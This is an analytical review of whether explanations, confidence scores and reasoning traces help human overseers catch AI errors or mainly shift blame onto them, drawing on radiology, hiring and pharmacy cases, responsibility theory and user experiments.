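# Whether explanations help human overseers of AI or mainly shift blame onto them

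## What is claimed, and how it can be tested

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems that the law classes as high-risk, and medicine and hiring are two of the fields where it matters most. Developers often add information to the output to help overseers judge it, such as a highlighted patch of an image, a percentage, or a paragraph of reasons. Supporters expect overseers to catch more errors with this information than without it. Critics charge that it seldom helps and mainly makes overseers answerable for errors they could not have caught.

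### A missed bleed

A radiologist is reading head scans on a busy shift. Software has outlined one region of the next scan and estimated the probability of a haemorrhage. She sees no bleeding and signs the report. But the patient was bleeding, treatment comes too late, and the family sues her.

The case is fictional but built from real parts. The lawsuit follows a scenario that a team led by the radiology researcher Michael Bernstein presented to mock jurors, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The outline and the score come from commercial products. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025) studied three such products in Moscow hospitals, one of which returns marked copies of the scan and a numerical probability.

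If the outline sat on the bleed, the system was right and she overruled it, perhaps because she took it for another false alarm. If it sat on a harmless calcification and the bleed was unmarked elsewhere, the system made an error and she failed to catch it. Overruling a correct flag may be the more common way to miss a bleed with such a tool, though the critics have the uncaught error in mind. In Moscow, experts rechecked 3,409 scans, of which 1,101 showed bleeding. Radiologists with access to the AI's results missed 12 bleeds, all of which the AI had flagged, and found all 45 that the AI missed. But the radiologists did not have to look at the AI's results, so they may never have seen some of those 12 flags. The experts could also see both the AI's result and the radiologist's report, so a bleed that both had missed would have been the hardest for them to find.

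The same tools also flagged 293 scans without any bleeding, which could teach radiologists to dismiss the flags. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who worked with a comparable overlay. Only 12 found false alarms rare enough to be acceptable. Yet 21 felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the software, and one wrote that it could "frame" them.

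### What overseers see, and what they answer for

Here, an overseer is anyone who must check an AI system's outputs and can accept, change or reject them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the clinician who uses a diagnostic tool from the senior colleague who audits the results, but allows one person to fill both roles. A radiologist who corrects the AI on her own patient's scan fills both.

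An explanation is whatever the overseer is shown as the reason for an output, such as highlighted image regions, weighted factors or a written justification. Many are post-hoc, meaning a separate technique produces them after the decision, for a model whose workings nobody can read directly. A confidence score is a number or phrase for how likely the system is to be right in a given case. It is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 80 percent of the outputs marked 80 percent are right. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its answer. Users often see only a summary of it.

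These categories overlap in practice. The outline on the head scan is partly an answer, because it shows where the bleed is, and partly an explanation, because it shows which region triggered the alarm. The score beside it also needs interpreting, since a 3 percent probability of haemorrhage means high confidence that there is none.

Blame, accountability and liability are also different forms of responsibility. Blame is the moral judgement that someone did wrong. Philosophers commonly hold that people are to blame only if they caused or contributed to the harm and understood enough of the situation to prevent it. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies these two conditions to oversight. Accountability is having to answer for a decision. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) adopts the political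 scientist Mark Bovens's account, in which one party owes another, the forum, reasons for what it did, and the forum may question those reasons, pass judgement and impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm.

The radiologist could face any of these without the others. A hospital inquiry might make her account for the report line by line and conclude that she did nothing wrong. In England she might be at fault and still not pay, because the law makes employers liable for their employees' negligence. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that even then the claim depends on a finding against the clinician herself.

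### Three questions inside one charge

The critics' charge runs together three questions that need different evidence:

1. Does the information help the overseer catch errors?
2. Is it true of the system?
3. Does its presence change whom people hold responsible?

The charge holds in full only if the answers are "no, or seldom", "often not" and "yes". Other combinations call for different complaints. If an explanation helps the overseer catch errors but also raises the blame she gets for the ones she misses, that may be fair, since she had a better chance of catching them. If it neither helps nor shifts blame, it wastes her time but does little other harm.

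An informative explanation helps the overseer only if it lets her catch errors she would otherwise have missed, given her time, skill and authority. Gaube and colleagues divide her job into steps at which an explanation can fail. The relevant cue must be available, she must notice it and interpret it correctly, and she must have the authority and a practical way to intervene. An outline that appears after she has signed the report fails at the first step. One that appears in time, but among dozens of false alarms, may fail when she tries to interpret it.

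An explanation or trace is faithful if it reports what drove the output, which is a separate matter from whether it helps the overseer. A faithful explanation can still be useless. Lima and colleagues relay the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that a map of the pixels that mattered does not describe how the model processed them. A made-up justification can also help by luck, if it happens to send the radiologist back to the right part of the image. But she can't know when that has happened, and she learns little about whether the system went wrong by checking reasons that did not drive the output.

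A blame shift here means that receiving information raises the responsibility placed on the overseer or lowers that placed on others. Testing for one requires comparing an overseer who had the explanation with one who did not, because being the overseer may attract blame on its own. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and the European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), cautions that adding a human to a decision should not become a way to deflect accountability for the system. Both warnings concern the human's presence rather than the explanation. Lima and colleagues do worry about explanations, but mostly that they will move blame to the algorithm or to the people it judges. They mention only in passing that responsibility may move from designers to users.

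### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

A test of whether explanations help an overseer catch errors should measure discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, separately from her general readiness to accept or reject. Measuring only overreliance, the acceptance of wrong outputs, can be misleading. An overseer can cut her overreliance to zero by rejecting everything, which would make the system pointless.

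In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, roughly the error rate of the Moscow tools. Without an explanation, the overseer accepts 90 percent of the right outputs and 60 percent of the wrong ones. Explanations A and B each raise her acceptance of right outputs to 95 percent, but she accepts 70 percent of the wrong ones with A and 30 percent with B.

| | Unaided | With explanation A | With explanation B |
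|---|---|---|---|
| Errors let through (of 100) | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| Good outputs rejected (of 900) | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Total mistakes | 150 | 115 | 75 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.03 | 1.12 | 2.17 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.77 | −1.08 | −0.56 |

Explanation A reduces the overseer's total mistakes from 150 to 115, so it would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. With it, she rejects 45 fewer good outputs but lets 10 more errors through. That trade is worthwhile only if letting an error through does less than four and a half times as much harm as rejecting a good output, and missing a brain haemorrhage surely does more harm than that. Accuracy is an even worse guide than this suggests, because she would make only 100 mistakes if she accepted all 1,000 outputs without looking, fewer than she makes either unaided or with explanation A.

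The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for error detection by overseers, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied it to people taking advice from AI. Let H be the share of right outputs she accepts and F the share of wrong outputs she accepts. Then

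d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)],

where Z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A larger d′ means better discrimination. A lower c means a greater readiness to accept, whatever the quality of the output.

Explanation A barely changes d′ but lowers c substantially. With it, the overseer accepts 70 percent of the wrong outputs and 95 percent of the right ones. If she had become readier to accept outputs without getting any better at telling right from wrong, accepting 70 percent of the wrong ones would have meant accepting about 94 percent of the right ones. Nearly all of A's effect could therefore have come from greater readiness to accept. Explanation B doubles d′. With it, she rejects fewer right outputs and accepts half as many wrong ones, and a change in readiness alone could not produce both.

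Something like pattern A occurs. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Those who received an AI recommendation with an explanation required less evidence before answering yes than those without AI, and the experiment detected no difference in how well the groups could tell whether the theme was present. This is not a direct instance of pattern A, because participants were looking for themes rather than for the AI's errors.

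### What each kind of evidence can settle

Philosophers can work out when it is fair to blame an overseer and what an explanation must first do for her. How often real explanations do this is an empirical question. Experiments with users come closest to answering it, provided they count separately how often users accept right and wrong outputs. Their weakness is that the AI errs often. It was right 77 percent of the time across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, and Benk and Miller set their AI's accuracy at 70 percent. A participant who meets an error in every third or fourth case has more reason to stay alert than a professional whose system seldom fails.

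Researchers can test a model's explanations without involving an overseer. They change something in the input, see whether the output changes, and check whether the explanation or trace mentions what they changed. The results are evidence about whether the explanation is true of the system, but not about what anyone would do with it. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, a review of AI in cancer surgery, therefore calls for evidence that an explanation is useful in the workflow as well as faithful to the system.

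Blame experiments can isolate the effect of an explanation if they vary it and hold the rest of the story fixed. Bernstein's team instead varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality and, for some of the more than 1,300 participants, whether they learned the AI's error rates. The results therefore concern the AI's verdict and do not separately estimate the effect of an outline or a score. The participants were also American laypeople, while in some countries court-appointed experts determine liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, reported in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, because nobody knew whether the pattern held in those countries.

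It also matters whose judgement an experiment records. Faas and colleagues asked 274 people who had overseen a simulated delivery drone how responsible they felt after a crash. Participants who had only one action available in the software felt less responsible than those with a choice, but the groups did not differ in how responsible they held the developer. The experiment varied choices rather than explanations, but it gives a reason to measure how responsible overseers hold both themselves and the developer, since they can feel less responsible without holding the developer more responsible.

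Statutes and judgments establish who must pay and what an overseer must receive, but not whether what she received helped her. Regulators could test that. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes possible compliance tests under the AI Act, ranging from an auditor's checklist to a trial in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while testers record whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. Explanation A could pass a checklist that required only that the overseer receive an explanation, but it would fail a trial that required her to let fewer errors through.

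Observing overseers at work captures the workload and interruptions that experiments leave out, but these studies often lack a comparison group. Khoruzhaya and colleagues used real reports from 67 medical organisations, but they had no radiologists who read without the AI, and none who saw its verdict without the outline. We therefore can't tell from their figures whether the outlines helped radiologists find any bleeds.

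## The theoretical case for and against

Written out in steps, the critics' charge runs like this:

1. It is fair to blame an overseer for an error only if she could have known of it and could have acted.
2. An explanation makes it look as if she could have known.
3. Often she could not use the explanation, because she lacked the time, skill or authority, or because it was untrue.
4. So people blame her more than is fair, and they blame those who could have fixed the system less.

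The critics who coined the debate's best-known terms, "moral crumple zone" and "liability sink", defend only parts of this argument. They wrote about people who work with automated systems, whether or not those systems provide explanations, so the claim about appearances needs other support.

### When blame is fair

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, spell out what the usual conditions for blame mean for an overseer, and include some freedom to act among them. An overseer has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She has epistemic access if she knows enough about her situation, including which action would avert the harm. She has self-control if she can choose any course open to her and carry it through, which a sleep-deprived or hopelessly bored person may be unable to do. On this account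 she is morally responsible for averting a risk exactly when she meets all of these conditions. She is an effective overseer exactly when she also has fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to avert it. With C, K, S and I for the conditions in that order, R for responsibility and E for effectiveness:

R ⇔ (C and K and S), and E ⇔ (R and I).

One consequence of these definitions helps the critics. If an overseer means well (I is true) but can't oversee effectively (E is false), then R must be false. An overseer who wants to catch errors but lacks adequate means to do so isn't morally responsible for missing them, so any blame she gets for those errors is excess. But this depends heavily on what counts as "adequate". Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and require only enough of it for the context, so after a real accident two people could accept the definitions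 and still disagree about whether forty seconds was enough time.

Explanations can supply only part of what an overseer needs. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, and in that list explainable AI contributes only to epistemic access. It does not fix what they call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Holding the overseer accountable may not help either. If she must file a report whenever she overrides the system, she may let a bad output stand because she fears she could not justify the override. An explanation might make this worse, since she would then have to argue against written reasons.

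Knowledge and control can also fail separately. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on military teams of humans and AI, describes some operators who understand the situation but feel like cogs in a machine, and others who also lack that understanding. Gaube and colleagues point to how detectable the errors are, a factor external to the overseer. Two equally careful radiologists could therefore deserve different amounts of blame for missing the same bleed because their hospitals bought different software.

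But ignorance is not always an excuse. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish direct from indirect responsibility. If a woman turns on a light and, by a freak accident, electrocutes her neighbour, she is directly responsible for flipping the switch but not for the death. If she had ignored an electrician's warning the day before, her ignorance would be her own fault, and she would be indirectly responsible for the death.

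### Crumple zones, liability sinks and scapegoats

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had limited control, and the technology keeps its reputation. Her main cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

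At Three Mile Island the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred the level from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. On Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At the most extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the only move that could have saved the plane, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, which discouraged the crew from continuing. Each warning was accurate, and anyone reading the transcript afterwards might ask how the crew could have ignored so many of them.

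Elish contrasts these accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in the 1980s. A software error made the screen indicate that no dose had been delivered, so technicians delivered more. They couldn't know about the fault unless patients complained of pain, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its maker. Operators were thus blamed only where they had some information, as one would expect if information makes a person look as if she could have known. But the accidents differed in other ways. The Therac-25 overdoses became public almost two years after they began, when investigators had already faulted the manufacturer, and the machine had plainly failed to work as designed. Three accidents are too few to show which difference explains the blame. Elish also writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly American ones, and leaves legal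 liability aside.

Lawton and colleagues extend the idea to law and medicine. A clinician may absorb liability for a recommendation she had little part in making, as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. She may not know that a system recommending diabetes treatment is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a case in which a chatbot recommends medicines the patient should not take and a nurse takes the blame for not catching the error. The clinician and the nurse are exposed to blame because of their position next to the machine, and neither case involves an explanation.

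Lawton and colleagues count explanations among the remedies, which is close to the opposite of the charge that explanations shift blame. They object to a role in which the clinician can only accept or replace the system's answer. They would rather have a diabetes system that predicted blood results or the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, perhaps with no recommendation, and they suggest that the explanation may be more useful than the recommendation. They argue that clinicians should be more comfortable accepting liability for decisions in which they have real understanding and agency.

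Lima and colleagues give two arguments that explanations themselves can shift blame. The first starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that to blame someone is to respond to the reasons she acted on. A system that produces reasons for its decisions looks like an agent that acted on them, so people may blame the system. The second argument concerns the people the system judges. Explanations are supposed to let a rejected loan applicant understand and contest the decision, which may suggest that she had some control over it. But if the reason given is that she has too little collateral, she may be unable to do anything about it. Developers choose what goes into the explanation, so they could stress the system's role or the applicant's and obscure their own.

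Neither argument applies to overseers unchanged, and theory alone does not settle whether explanations shift blame toward them or away from them. The argument about apparent control seems to apply more strongly, because the overseer gets the reasons before the decision is final and can reject it. But this also gives her some real control, which makes it harder to call the blame a mistake. The argument about apparent agency implies a shift in the other direction, because if the explanation makes the system look like a colleague with its own reasons, people may blame the system more and the human who believed it less. A plausible but false explanation might even excuse her, since a reasonable person would have found it convincing.

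### Whether reasons supply the missing knowledge

Baum and colleagues have the opposite worry, that nobody will be to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no human foresaw or controlled its behaviour well enough to answer for it. In Baum and colleagues' example, an automated hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last. If the system rejects her because of her race and nobody could have foreseen it, she has been wronged and has no one to be angry with. They want a human to make the final decision, partly so that she can hold someone responsible and partly because the prospect of blame makes people careful.

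They argue that a human is not enough without an explanation. Suppose Herbert, a personnel manager, follows the advice of an accredited system and has no reason to suspect bias. He knows that he is rejecting April, a candidate, but he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't responsible for the discrimination. If an explanation shows that the system gave great weight to her college, her hobbies and her postcode, he may notice that the college is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black. He can then check how the system rated similar candidates.

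Explanations matter most when Herbert and the system disagree. Herbert has put April among his top three, but the system has not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected a pattern he missed, that applicants with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without the system's reasons, he can't tell which, and his decision will be arbitrary. Knowing the reasons would let him find out whether he and the system differ over the facts, such as how much experience April has, or over how much weight to give them. Baum and colleagues think that a counterfactual alone is less helpful for this. If Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April had her mother not bribed Yale to admit her, he can't tell whether it ignored the degree, counted the bribe against her, or both.

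This directly challenges the claim that overseers often can't use explanations, but the challenge depends on the kind of explanation they get. Baum and colleagues say an explanation must give the information that actually contributed to the output, leave out confabulations, and often be quick to grasp. They concede that a neural network's workings may not translate into reasons that humans can follow, and suggest approximating the network with a simpler model. Herbert must also know beforehand that such systems can discriminate, or he won't see why the postcode matters. And when there's too little time to hand over control with an explanation, as in some automated driving, they would sometimes accept the responsibility gap.

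Both sides think it is fair to blame someone only if they have the relevant knowledge, but they disagree about how often real explanations provide it. Baum and colleagues show what a good explanation would do for Herbert, but this is not evidence that he will get one. Their starting point, the aim of having someone to blame, also carries a risk. A company could adopt that aim, appoint a human overseer and supply explanations without ever checking whether they work. Baum and colleagues do not endorse this. They note that blaming people who could not have known might also make them careful, but they think many would find such incentives unpalatable, and they see no need to go so far.

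In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, an Oxford thesis, Mishra questions whether accountability requires explanations and argues that doctors have reasonable alternatives. One possible alternative is a track record. Baum and colleagues grant that a track record can settle some disagreements between a human and a system, but it can't when both have equally good records, and in hiring it's hard to tell who was right. Track records are more useful in radiology, because later scans often reveal whether a patient was bleeding. A table of the kinds of bleed the software tends to miss might help a radiologist more than an outline on the scan. If she ignored the table and missed a bleed, it could be fair to blame her even without an explanation of that output, so removing explanations would not by itself free overseers from fair blame.

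### A true explanation that nobody can read

A thought experiment shows how an explanation can be true without being useful. A hospital pharmacist gives final approval to drug orders prepared by an AI system. For each order, her screen scrolls through a true and complete 1,200-word explanation of how the system arrived at the dose, then moves to the next order after 20 seconds. One explanation includes, about 700 words in, the statement that the system took the patient's weight to be 154 kilograms. The patient actually weighs 154 pounds, or 70 kilograms, so the dose is more than twice what it should be. The pharmacist approves it, and the patient is harmed.

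At 240 words a minute, she has time to read 80 words, a fifteenth of the text. She has a working reject button, she is awake, and she wants to do the job well. By Sterz and colleagues' definitions, she lacks only epistemic access, and that is enough to free her from responsibility for the overdose. Baum and colleagues would presumably agree, since they require that a person be in a position to know, and words moving faster than anyone can read do not put her in that position. An investigator who opens the log the next morning can read all of it in five minutes, and it will look to him as if she had the answer in front of her.

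If she had a pause button, she could read every text in full, but her output would fall from 180 orders an hour to 12. If the hospital has hired enough pharmacists to allow that, she could have known, and it is fair to blame her. If it still expects 180, she can pause only for the occasional order that looks strange. Whether she is to blame then depends on whether anything in the order, or in the first 80 words of the text, would have struck a competent pharmacist as strange.

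She could instead have the same 20 seconds but see only one line, "Dose calculated for a body weight of 154 kg". This is far less complete than the original text, but she can read it in about two seconds. If the patient's weight is also on the screen, she can catch the error, and it is fair to blame her if she doesn't. The shorter explanation therefore helps her, but it also exposes her to more deserved blame than the original text, which was useless to her.

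### Accepting a job that nobody could do

The pharmacist with the scrolling screen did know that she was approving orders she had not checked. Baum and colleagues hold that people are responsible for actions under particular descriptions. She is responsible for approving an order unread, but not directly responsible for approving an overdose, because she could not have known that it was one. Holding her indirectly responsible requires finding fault with an earlier choice, such as taking the job, staying in it or keeping quiet about the screen.

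The same tests apply to each of those choices. She may not have known when she took the job that the display was unreadable. Once she knew, she could have resigned, but the hospital would presumably have replaced her and the patient would have received the same dose. Complaining might have prevented the dose if anyone with authority read complaints, but otherwise it was a pseudo-option. Sterz and colleagues say that an unattractive option is still a real one, so the fear of losing her wages does not remove her choice. That fear does seem a reason to blame her less than a senior pharmacist who could easily have had the screen changed.

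*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) focuses on the role rather than the person, and considers whether the role demands too much of the nearest operator or gives her conflicting duties. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness, but can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper. The designer of such a role has usually had more time to notice the problem than the person who fills it.

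Still, accepting the role can be wrong. By signing, the pharmacist assures patients and colleagues that somebody has checked the dose. If she knows this is false and has a real chance to say so, she does wrong by keeping quiet. But she does this 180 times an hour, and signing the order that contains the error is no worse than signing the others. It would be odd to ignore the practice for years and then hold her responsible for the one order that went badly. The hospital set the pace and relied on her signature, so it shares responsibility for the false assurance.

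### Whether more blame for her means less for others

The last step of the argument makes two claims, that the overseer receives too much blame and that others receive less, and the second does not follow from the first. *Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021) argues that responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided among people. How responsible someone is for an outcome depends on facts about her, the outcome and the relation between them, not on how responsible anyone else is. Sterz and colleagues likewise allow an overseer and a deployer to be responsible for the same risk. The vendor whose software misread the pharmacist's order deserves the same blame whether or not the pharmacist was careless.

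However, people may not get the blame they deserve. The same article says that much ordinary thought and talk about responsibility commits the fallacy. If so, people who blame the overseer will tend to excuse the vendor without good reason. The objection therefore refutes the critics' claim as logic, but makes it more credible as a prediction of how people will assign blame.

Attention is also limited, and it often goes first to the person closest to the accident. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Elish recounts that within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later federal investigators reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that automatic braking, which might have stopped the car, had been disabled. They also cited the driver's failure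 to brake in time, and she was suspected of streaming a show on her phone. She may well have deserved blame, but that would not clear the company.

Misplaced blame can also leave the fault uncorrected. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects a single report. In systemic oversight, developers watch for trends across many cases and retrain the system. In compliance oversight, an officer can order the developers to do so. If an inquiry stops at the pharmacist, the developers have less reason to correct how their software reads weights, and the next pharmacist will face the same error.

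An explanation could prevent blame from shifting onto the overseer as easily as cause it. Baum and colleagues point out that a human in the loop is well placed to notice a system's repeated errors, and so to show that its developers are at fault. The log that makes the pharmacist look informed also records that the software mistook pounds for kilograms, which a vendor would find hard to explain away.

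## Experiments with explanations of predictions

The personnel manager in Baum and colleagues' example could catch a hiring system's bias by reading its reasons. Researchers have often tested whether real people catch errors this way. In their experiments, a predictive model gives an answer, such as a diagnosis, and the person making the decision also sees which factors or parts of an image the model used.

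### How to test an explanation

In the standard experiment, people make decisions without AI, with the AI's answer alone, and with the answer plus an explanation. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the explanation. Comparing explained answers with unaided decisions doesn't isolate it, because people who see the AI's answers may do better simply by copying the good ones.

An experiment can measure overreliance only if some of the AI's advice is wrong. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them more trusting also made them more accurate. Most researchers avoid this problem by choosing cases that the model gets wrong, or by simulating an AI that errs at a set rate.

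A few experiments also falsify the explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose a dose unaided, then after seeing the model's dose, and again after seeing its explanation. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanation's weights among the factors without telling the clinicians. If shuffled explanations persuade people as well as real ones do, the content of the explanations can't be what persuades them.

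### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised experiment published in the medical journal JAMA, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer keep the blood supplied with oxygen or cleared of carbon dioxide. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

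Clinicians diagnosed two cases unaided and six with a model's predictions. The model was sound for three of the six and had been deliberately biased for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions.

| | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
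| Sound model, no explanation | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Sound model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, no explanation | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations did not undo the harm from the biased model. It lowered clinicians' performance by 11 points without explanations and by about 2 points less with them. Even that difference may be chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. At the top of that range, more than a third of the loss would remain.

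The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the AI's explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Most clinicians still got little from the explanations, and misleading explanations can't be the reason. Anyone who later reviewed a wrong diagnosis could use the highlighted bone to blame the clinician, as the critics fear.

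Adding explanations to the biased model's predictions slightly raised clinicians' accuracy rather than lowering it further, so the experiment does not suggest that explanations made them more credulous. The clinicians also worked from written cases and could not re-examine the patients, so real diagnoses may offer more chances to correct a mistake.

### Agreement, whether or not the AI is right

An earlier experiment did find that explanations made people more credulous. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions like those on American law school admission tests. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone (84 percent on the reviews and 65 percent on the logic questions).

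Using an AI about as accurate as the people it advised fixed a flaw in earlier work. When the AI is much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it raises their score, so an explanation that is only persuasive looks useful. In one earlier experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, the AI 87 percent, and people with the AI's help 75 percent.

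Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a sentence or two of expert-written argument for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone, 89 percent with the answer and confidence score, and 88 percent when highlights for the predicted answer were added. Explanations didn't significantly improve scores on the other two tasks either.

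These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Higher-quality explanations did not help much. When a member of the team picked out the most convincing phrases by hand, people were not significantly more accurate than with the automatic highlights.

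The team also tried showing the case for the AI's second-choice answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful recommendations less often, but they still had to find a better answer when they disagreed, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Book reviews were the exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw its reasons were about 5 percent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suspect this was because most people found these mistakes easy to spot. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, so a few obvious errors could have taught them to be careful.

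### Cheaper than doing it yourself

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people have a sensible reason to ignore explanations, since checking them takes effort. If reading the explanation takes as long as doing the task, people may as well do the task themselves or trust the AI. An explanation should reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer with it takes much less effort than doing the task from scratch.

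A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *L* what the person loses by accepting a wrong answer, and *k* the cost of a check that always finds the error and puts it right. Checking is worthwhile if

k < p × L.

The team tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only the exit the AI chose, while others also saw its path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

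The drawn path made no detectable difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. They also got more mazes right overall, so they were not simply rejecting more answers.

The form of the explanation mattered as much as its content. When the AI gave the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted about as many wrong answers as people who got no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. The pharmacist with the scrolling screen had much the same problem as the people who got the path in words.

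Raising *L* by paying participants 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced the number of wrong answers they accepted. If the AI errs one time in five, skipping the check costs an average of 10 cents a maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower.

By the same arithmetic, people have less reason to check systems that seldom fail. If the AI erred once in a hundred mazes, checking would be worth half a cent even at the higher rate, so it would have to take a twentieth of the effort to be equally worthwhile. A missed brain haemorrhage matters vastly more than 50 cents, but most of the harm falls on the patient, while the radiologist has to make the effort. Holding her responsible gives her more reason to check but doesn't make checking easier, and if she has no time for it, she will be blamed more and catch no more errors.

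### A path through a maze and a heat map on a scan

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

Suppose an AI recommends exit C of a large maze that takes a person three minutes to solve. If the AI also draws its path, the person can trace the line in twenty seconds. If the line reaches C without crossing a wall, C is the way out, regardless of how the AI found it. If the line crosses a wall, the person knows not to rely on it, and only then has to spend three minutes solving the maze.

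Suppose an AI predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and a heat map highlights the lower part of the right lung. The map shows the clinician which area influenced the prediction, but she still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia or fluid from a failing heart, and the map does not help her do that. If the prediction is wrong, the map may even reassure her, because the lung is a sensible place to find signs of pneumonia. If the map highlights a rib instead, she has reason to distrust the prediction, but the patient may still have pneumonia, so she has to read the X-ray from scratch.

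The outline that head-scan software draws around a suspected bleed is an intermediate case. The radiologist can quickly check the outlined spot, which can help her dismiss false alarms. If the software misses a bleed, there is no outline to help her find it, so she has to search the whole scan, and she might later have to answer for the miss.

Fok and Weld use a maze puzzle to show how much an explanation may need to contain. If the task is to find which of three exits has the shortest route, showing a path to the recommended exit helps little, because the routes to the other two might be shorter. They predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help. Many real explanations are like the single path because they support one diagnosis without giving the clinician a way to compare it with the others.

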